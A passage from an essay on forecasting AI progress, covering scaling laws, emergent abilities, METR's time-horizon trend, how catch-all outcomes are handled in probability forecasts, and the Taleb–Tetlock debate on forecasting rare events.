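| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |

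The gap on the first statement, about scaling, was the largest in the survey. Part of it may be ignorance, because people with no idea what their colleagues think will probably guess about half. That would also make the estimate in the second row look better informed than it was. But ignorance can't explain why respondents thought the first statement was more popular than the view that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as diagrams of how the words in a sentence relate. 50% agreed about linguistic structure, almost three times as many as agreed about scaling.

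These answers, given just before ChatGPT, are a more reliable record than later testimony of the form researchers expected progress to take. Half the respondents thought that some problems would require the kind of structure that language models lack. But a researcher could doubt that scaling would solve practically everything and still expect a very good chatbot, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence.

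Survey respondents guessed that 47% of their field believed in scaling. A researcher who relied on that guess would later remember about half the field as believers, and would therefore underestimate how many colleagues had reason to be surprised. The sample may exaggerate the gap between the guess and actual belief, since it covers only about 5% of eligible authors and overrepresents Americans and probably Twitter users. But for the guess to be right, the other 95% would have to agree with the statement about scaling nearly three times as often as those who answered.

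More confident respondents didn't make better guesses. Those who were completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

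## How far scaling experiments can predict new abilities

In a 2022 survey, few language researchers thought scaling would be enough. By then, developers had been measuring the effects of scaling for more than two years. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger and more expensive model will turn out. Unlike an interview, this method records a prediction before the result is known.

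### The formula

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is the average of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates the loss to the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training.

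Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. As long as data and training time were not the limit, the loss followed a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^*α*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *N*₀ (about 8.8 × 10¹³) and *α* (about 0.076) are constants that the researchers fitted to their measurements. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The researchers also fitted formulas of the same form relating loss to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and to computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

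The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that allows for this:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*D* is the number of training tokens. *E*, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. *A* and *B* are fitted constants (406.4 and 410.7). The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

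DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, of which limited data accounts for 0.25 and limited size for only 0.05. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

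This contradicted earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Both teams' curves were smooth and fitted well, but each curve describes only one way of training models, and a better way will produce a different curve.

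### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Knowing that loss fell from 1.99 to 1.94 isn't enough to work out what the new model can do. On MMLU, the exam on which the Hypermind forecasters had to predict scores, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%, but the formula for loss doesn't predict either score. Kaplan and colleagues had warned about this in 2020, comparing the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

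*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) examines the mismatch between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%, even though loss fell steadily as the models grew. The paper compares the difference in predictability to weather, where single days are much harder to predict than seasonal averages.

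A model can gain an ability without a noticeable change in its average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero as it learns to add. Its average loss falls by 5/100,000, or 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they conclude that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the smaller models' results. One case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame, and proposed training one that reads text in both directions.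 Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times the computing power.

### How the scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers marked the answers. If an answer counts only when all ten of its steps are right, and each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

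| Chance that each step is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that gets half the steps right has learned a good deal, but on a test with 100 problems it has a 91% chance of scoring zero. If it does, a researcher would record that it lacks the ability. A model a few sizes larger then scores 60%, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly.

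Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its close relatives, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jump became a steady rise. When they kept the strict marking but used many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In a large collection of tests where other researchers had reported emergent abilities, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the reports, though that share would mean less if most of the tests used those rules anyway. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks just by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

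The argument works fairly well on the addition figures too. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits. Accuracy on single digits therefore rose fairly gradually, by about 20 points in the rough doubling from 6 to 13 billion parameters and by an average of about 13 points in each of the nearly four doublings from 13 to 175 billion. These numbers are only rough because real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit.

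### What partial credit leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that on six of their tasks the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought strict scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear on tasks where the model only has to pick one option, so success doesn't depend on getting several steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these tasks are also scored all-or-nothing, and that one Google model's jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. But Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, says the literature contains jumps even with one-step predictions and gradual measures.

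The practical objection seems stronger to me. Someone who wants a sum done needs the whole answer, so a model that gets most of the digits right is no use to them. Quanta Magazine reports that Wei has made this point about arithmetic. The computer scientist Tianshi Li adds that Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to tell beforehand which measures will jump, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

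A smooth curve can also be hard to forecast from. On a problem that takes 100 correct steps, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds 90% of the time. A forecaster who misjudges accuracy per step by less than one percentage point can therefore misjudge the success rate by more than 50 points.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A larger model might raise its probability for the right option from 20% to 40% and still fail, because its probability for one of the wrong options rose to 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one.

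### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions that the company made before the model was finished. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. Shortly after training began, OpenAI fitted a formula to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power: *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is computing power, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The formula predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately.

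The second prediction was of an ability. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict its results on most of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. It averaged the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Like log-odds, this scale makes slow early progress visible, and the jump in the ten-step example mostly disappears.

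OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third easiest group, where the prediction was very close. It says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to plot. That excludes the most interesting case, a truly new ability that the small models never show.

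OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible when somebody made it, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well, so anyone who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a decline. OpenAI describes no prediction for the bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 had scored among the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 scored among the top 10%.

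### Forecasting task scores since 2025

Later researchers have tried to predict scores on many benchmarks, as OpenAI did for one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple straight-line law in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

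*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is much more optimistic. In its 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, a formula based only on the training budget described accuracy on several popular benchmarks well. This may not conflict with the result from Lourie and colleagues, because a team that trains all its models in the same way removes most of the variation they found across different set-ups. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, points to evidence that loss is a good guide to ability as long as the training text stays the same. That condition is not met when developers improve their training text from one model to the next.

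The lowest error comes from using a neural network instead of a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns to forecast other models' scores from how their accuracy has changed so far during training and from their losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped formula. It also worked on tasks that were not in its own training data, but it still had to be given the task and the model's earlier scores on it.

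A low error can also make a prediction method look better than it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier findings that training models on the tested tasks can make their scores look more predictable.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks fill up, and a score of 60% on one can't be compared with 60% on another. METR gets round this by measuring models in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks that take between one second and 30 hours, and had each model try every task about eight times. They then fitted this formula to each model's results:

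*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. So *h*, the model's time horizon, is the length of task it completes half the time. Horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter.

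The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that models would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Most of the uncertainty about such dates comes from the growth rate. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours, or a month of work, takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take until the end of 2028. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for the first part of 2025, which would move the date up to September 2027.

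So far the slower rate has predicted too little progress. Starting from o3, it predicted a horizon of about 5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, was about 12 hours. The old trend would have taken around 560 days to reach 12 hours, but the models took about 295, an error of −0.9 on the doubling scale. In January, Ajeya Cotra had adjusted the trend upward to make a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

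But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range is close to what the old trend predicted. The suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the new models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even an enlarged suite was nearly saturated, and METR added its last point to the original plot in May. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

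In an outside reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift predicted dates by only a little over five months at the 2025 rate.

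In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

The choice of tasks matters more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's estimates of how long tasks take humans explain part of the difference. A forecaster using that benchmark would have expected models to reach a given time horizon in about half the time.

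The trend also depends on the resources developers use, such as computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon. The model excludes the possibility that AI greatly speeds up its own development, which would make the horizon grow faster.

Knowing when AI will gain an ability isn't enough to predict when that ability will have effects. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that take a skilled person a full working year, but says that the result cannot be used to predict when customers will stop buying software and build their own.

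### Tasks nobody has written, and methods nobody has tried

All these methods predict the score on a task that someone has already written down. OpenAI could forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions because HumanEval existed. The company could not have learned from that curve that it should start measuring agents that work on software for hours. Ganguli and colleagues similarly argue that a finished model may have abilities that nobody knows about until someone types the right request. For example, a company built a fantasy role-playing game on GPT-3, and players discovered that they could get it to talk about anything.

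METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No one could have predicted either result from the original plot, because a program could check the solutions to all of its tasks. Models may just develop judgment later. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier software tasks but were improving about as fast on them as on cleaner ones. A second round of results on the new tasks would show whether models are improving as quickly on those too.

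A scaling curve also can't predict changes to the training method behind it. One such change, training models further on written instructions, is part of what later made ChatGPT useful. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, this extra training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only when the model had 68 billion. A lab that tested the idea only on small models would have dropped it. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which it starts to help isn't fixed.

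Reinforcement learning changed the curve again. OpenAI found that training GPT-4 on human feedback did not change its average score on multiple-choice exam questions, so in 2023 the curve for text prediction was still a fair guide to such scores. Developers then began rewarding models for solving long problems, and by 2025 o3 was further above METR's long-run trend than chance would easily explain.

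Knowing about the new method was not enough to predict when AI would reach a given level of ability. ryan_greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning would bring the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. The time horizon was still shorter than that in August, when ryan_greenblatt wrote that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. METR's estimate passed 8 hours about six months later.

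## What a probability forecast can say about outcomes nobody listed

A scaling curve can predict results only for tasks that someone has already written down. A probability forecast looks more flexible, because the forecaster can add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call a catch-all, and give it, say, 10%. Choosing that number is easy enough, but working out how to update it as news comes in is much harder.

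### Why scoring needs a complete list

The Brier score compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happened, so somebody has to list the possible outcomes first. The probabilities must add up to 100%, which makes sense only if one of the listed outcomes is bound to occur. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), a reprint of the statistician Barnard's remarks from a 1962 volume, argues that scientific explanations never meet this condition, because nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

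A scored question can cover unlisted outcomes by including a catch-all option. If the AI Digest organizers had added a third option for any other outcome to their cancelled question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, they could have scored it, and a forecaster who gave that option 5% would have scored better than one who gave it 0%.

The credit is crude, though. Suppose two forecasters both give 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to "something else", and then D happens. Both get a penalty of (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 on "something else", even if one had D in mind and the other added the 10% out of general caution.

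### Updating "something else"

The philosopher Abner Shimony, writing about scientific theories, recommended giving the catch-all a fairly high probability because science is difficult and the right theory may well be one that nobody has proposed yet. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, agrees that scientists have often been choosing between theories before anyone had thought of the eventual winner.

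The probability given to "something else" becomes hard to update when new evidence arrives. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing probabilities, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's old probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing this evidence if that outcome is the true one, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A forecaster can often estimate the likelihood for a named outcome. But "something else" includes every idea nobody has had, and some of those ideas would make the evidence certain while others would rule it out. Salmon calls estimating this likelihood "an attempt to guess the future history of science".

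In an invented example, a forecaster in 2014 gives a 50% chance that general-purpose AI will come from agents trained on games, 30% that it will come from brain emulation and 20% that it will come from something else. A program then beats the world's best Go players. The forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if game training is the right route, and a 20% chance if emulation is.

| Chance of the Go result under "something else" | Game-trained agents | Brain emulation | Something else |
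|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 50% | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| 100% | 61% | 9% | 30% |

The forecaster has no good way to choose between the rows. Salmon's solution is to compare only the named options. Game training is 6.7 times as likely as emulation in every row, because the unknown likelihood cancels out and (0.50 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.20) = 6.7. This is enough for a scientist deciding which of two theories to work with, but much less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know how likely it is that both named options are wrong.

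Evidence can still favour the catch-all if every named option explains it poorly. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute among physicists over whether light consists of waves or particles. David Brewster pointed out that sunlight passed through certain gases has dark lines in its spectrum, which neither theory could explain. Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong, and such lines later helped to overthrow classical physics.

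Suppose the forecaster, still at 50% for game training, 30% for emulation and 20% for "something else", hears about GPT-3 instead of the Go program. The forecaster thinks GPT-3 had a 5% chance of appearing if game training is the right route and a 2% chance if emulation is, for a weighted average of about 4%. The catch-all therefore gains if GPT-3 had more than a 4% chance under "something else". If that chance was 20%, the catch-all rises from 20% to 56%. The forecaster still has to guess that chance, but even a rough guess is enough to tell whether the catch-all should rise or fall.

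Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all such as "everything not on my list" means anything definite. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that it makes sense only against a complete set of possibilities, some of which whoever writes the list can't describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that the usual case against catch-alls fails and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning works well for new ideas. The dispute matters less for a scored forecast, because a judge can decide afterward that none of the named outcomes covers what happened.

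### Adding a new outcome to the list

Sometimes a forecaster thinks of a new outcome after giving probabilities to the old ones. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this. The new outcome takes some probability, and the old ones shrink in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. If A is at 0.60 and B at 0.40, and a new outcome C gets 0.25, the old outcomes share the remaining 0.75:

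- A: 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45
- B: 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. The forecaster has to get the 0.25 from somewhere else. Karni and Vierø (2016) later added beliefs about the chance of discovering something unimaginable today, which serve much the same purpose as a catch-all.

The rule seems reasonable in simple cases. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone guessing which foreign film a cinema will show remembers that it could be a drama, as well as a thriller or a comedy. That gives them no reason to change the odds that the film is in German rather than French.

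But a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, your partner says she has to work late, and you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This would also explain what you saw, so the ratio of the probability of an affair to that of friendship should fall.

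Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a problem that is harder to avoid. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You give "heads", "tails" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each, since you think "tails" and "lion" are the same result. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If the ratio between your probabilities for "tails" and "lion" has to stay at one, Stonehenge must get probability zero, however many such coins exist.

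Applying the rule only to outcomes that exclude each other, such as heads and lion, doesn't fix it. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and lion shrink to 0.4 each. The chance of tails (lion or Stonehenge) is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is wrong for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the whole 0.2 should come from the lion.

Yet in a case with the same structure, shrinking both probabilities is right. You hear someone singing in the shower of a flat, and you think it must be either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of, so you give each 0.5. When it occurs to you that the flat may have a second tenant, it seems natural to take probability from the landlord and Bob equally. The original probabilities are the same as in the coin case. Mahtani concludes that how you should adjust your probabilities depends on the attitudes you had towards the new possibility before you consciously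 thought of it.

AI forecasters face the same choice. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gives a 50% chance that AI will win olympiad gold by 2025, assuming that any such system will write its proofs in Lean. A colleague then suggests that a language model might win with proofs in ordinary prose, and the forecaster gives that a 20% chance.

| Basis of the original 50% | No gold | Gold in Lean | Gold in prose | Gold by either route |
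|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general trend in AI mathematics | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The difficulty of writing proofs in Lean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the forecaster was wrong only about the form, and the date stands. In the second, thinking of another route also makes an earlier date more likely. So a forecaster who writes down reasons as well as numbers will find it easier to revise the forecast later. For such cases, Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes first working out how the new possibility changes the set of old ones and only then assigning probabilities.

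### Estimating how often something new turns up

None of these rules gives the probability of the catch-all itself. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that bases this probability on the person's past experience of failing to think of things.

Statisticians have a more exact method for a related problem. An ecologist who has caught 40 butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of butterflies caught. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

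This works because we can treat each of the 40 butterflies as the latest catch. It would have been new to the other 39 only if its species appears once in the collection, so the share of such butterflies estimates how often the next catch will be a new species.

Suppose an analyst sorts 40 recent developments in AI into kinds, and eight of the kinds appear only once. The analyst can then estimate the chance that the next development will be of a new kind as 8/40, or 20%. If that is right, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten developments is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The analyst can check the estimate later, because about eight of the next 40 developments should belong to kinds not seen in the first 40.

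The method assumes that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging mixture. AI developments are not much like that. After ChatGPT succeeded, for example, other companies built chatbots too. A record full of imitations contains few kinds that appear only once, so the estimate will be low even if something completely different is about to appear.

The mixture also changes, so an estimate based on mathematics from the fifty years up to 2025 would have been a poor guide to 2026.

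Another weakness is that the analyst decides what counts as a kind. Suppose two of the eight one-off kinds are "wins a school mathematics contest" and "wins a university mathematics contest". If the analyst merges them, the combined kind appears twice, so only six one-off kinds remain and the estimate falls to 15%. Biologists also argue about where one species ends and another begins, but they have far more evidence to use.

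Records of AI developments are also selective. Journalists may report the first example of something and ignore the second, which would raise the estimate. The method also counts every development equally, so it doesn't indicate how important the next new kind will be. An analyst could still learn something by calculating the estimate separately for each year. If the mixture were stable, later developments would increasingly belong to kinds already on the cumulative list. A forecaster has good reason to keep a large catch-all if the share of new kinds stays high each year.

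### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He reasoned that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict what people will learn in the future, because anyone who could would already know it. If he is right, forecasting AI looks hopeless, since progress in AI consists largely of people finding out how to do things.

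The argument holds for the content of a discovery. Anyone who wrote out the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 would have proved the hypothesis then. But forecasting that a proof will arrive by a certain year doesn't require knowing the proof. Most mathematicians also believed the hypothesis was true long before anyone could prove it.

People can also forecast the direction of progress. Steinhardt's forecast came close on the MATH benchmark in 2023, though he partly misjudged the techniques. Gwern could argue that larger text predictors would keep gaining abilities even though he didn't know which ability would come next.

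Forecasts of the form AI will take are an intermediate case. Kokotajlo could describe chatbots and models that write notes to themselves without being able to build good ones. The more technical detail such a description includes, the closer it comes to being the invention itself, so Popper's argument applies much less to a rough description than to a detailed one.

Popper accepted that people can make some social predictions, such as what will happen under stated conditions. A scaling law is this sort of prediction, because it holds only if developers keep training their models in the same way.

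His argument does apply to forecasts of speed when the discovery is a better way of making discoveries. People solved famous problems at a steady rate for fifty years, so extrapolating that rate was reasonable until language models began solving them. A forecaster could have expected a change like this without knowing what it would be, but predicting its size and timing would have required knowing a lot about a method that did not yet exist.

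### Taleb and Tetlock

A good estimate of an event's probability may still be a poor guide to how much the event matters. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has made this criticism of Philip Tetlock's work on superforecasters. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue against relying on single forecasts for fat-tailed quantities, in which a few extreme cases can outweigh all the others.

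Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, make the argument precise. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a loss exceeds *x*. For any threshold *K*, the part of the average loss that comes from losses above *K* is:

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

Forecasters in a tournament estimate only *P*(*K*). If the true chance that an AI incident will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year is 1%, the first term is $10 million. The second term depends on how quickly the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls as *x* grows. If that chance is proportional to 1/*x*^*α*, the second term is $10 million / (*α* − 1) for any *α* above 1.

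| *α* | Second term | Both terms | Average loss once damage passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5 million | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1.1 | $100 million | $110 million | $11 billion |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A forecast of 1% is equally correct in every row, although the danger in the second row is more than seven times that in the first. Taleb and colleagues put pandemics and wars in the last row. The number of people and amount of property in the world limit real losses, but in that row the average loss depends mostly on how bad the worst case could be. They also complain that a word such as "war" covers anything from 200 deaths to a million, so a forecast of whether one will happen leaves out most of what a government needs to know.

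Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting programme was never meant to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies wanted analysts to make better short-term judgments, and the organizers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

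Tetlock and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. Better forecasting makes it easier to tell real threats from false alarms, and governments then have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustration, to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of threats raises those rates to 90% and 96%. The example supports their case well at moderate levels of caution, but forecasting skill makes little difference at the extreme caution Taleb favours for systemic risks.

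They also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. He and his co-authors accept that some warnings are frivolous, and deciding which ones requires some judgment of how likely a disaster is. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

This seems right, but it doesn't show that tournaments can supply the probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody has tested how quickly. For very unlikely events they suggest a different scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln *p* when an event forecast with probability *p* happens. The olympiad gold medal shows how this differs from the Brier score.

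| Probability given to olympiad gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 2.5 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 3.8 |
| 0.01% (invented) | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% (invented) | 1 | Infinite |

Someone who thought gold practically impossible does only slightly worse than the superforecasters under the Brier score, but the penalty more than doubles under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a strong reason to assign some probability to a catch-all, because if an unlisted outcome happens and they gave it zero probability, they receive an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset.

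Taleb and colleagues doubt that more accurate probabilities change what anyone does, and ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and colleagues use an example with a larger change, asking what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. They add that people could have imagined COVID-19, since textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier.

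*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) gives Taleb's side some support. In a large set of expert forecasts, the errors appeared to have very fat tails, and simulations showed that averages of such figures may never stabilize. Most of the AI panels report medians, which a few wild answers affect much less, but a median also hides the one panelist who correctly expected something extreme.

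Taleb's approach has an advantage for outcomes nobody has listed, because a forecast of total damage covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. But estimating the tail requires a long record. Historians can count the deaths from centuries of wars and epidemics, whereas AI has caused few large losses so far, and with so little data it would be hard to tell an *α* of 3 from one of 1.1.

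Forecasters can use the same idea for ordinary quantities such as revenue. A wide enough range for AI companies' revenue allows for a successful product that nobody has imagined yet. The AI Digest forecasters could have done this, but many gave ranges that were too narrow.

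## Tests of methods meant to catch unlisted outcomes

People outside AI also give ranges that are too narrow. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that this happens 20% to 50% of the time. In one case, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

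A list of possible outcomes can be too narrow in the same way. Researchers have tested whether people notice what a list leaves out, and have tried several ways to compensate for the omissions.

### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each cause accounted for. One group saw a diagram with six causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Another group's diagram left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The researchers told both groups that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

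Students with the full diagram put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the three causes that the short diagram left out. Students with the short diagram should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only about 14% there.

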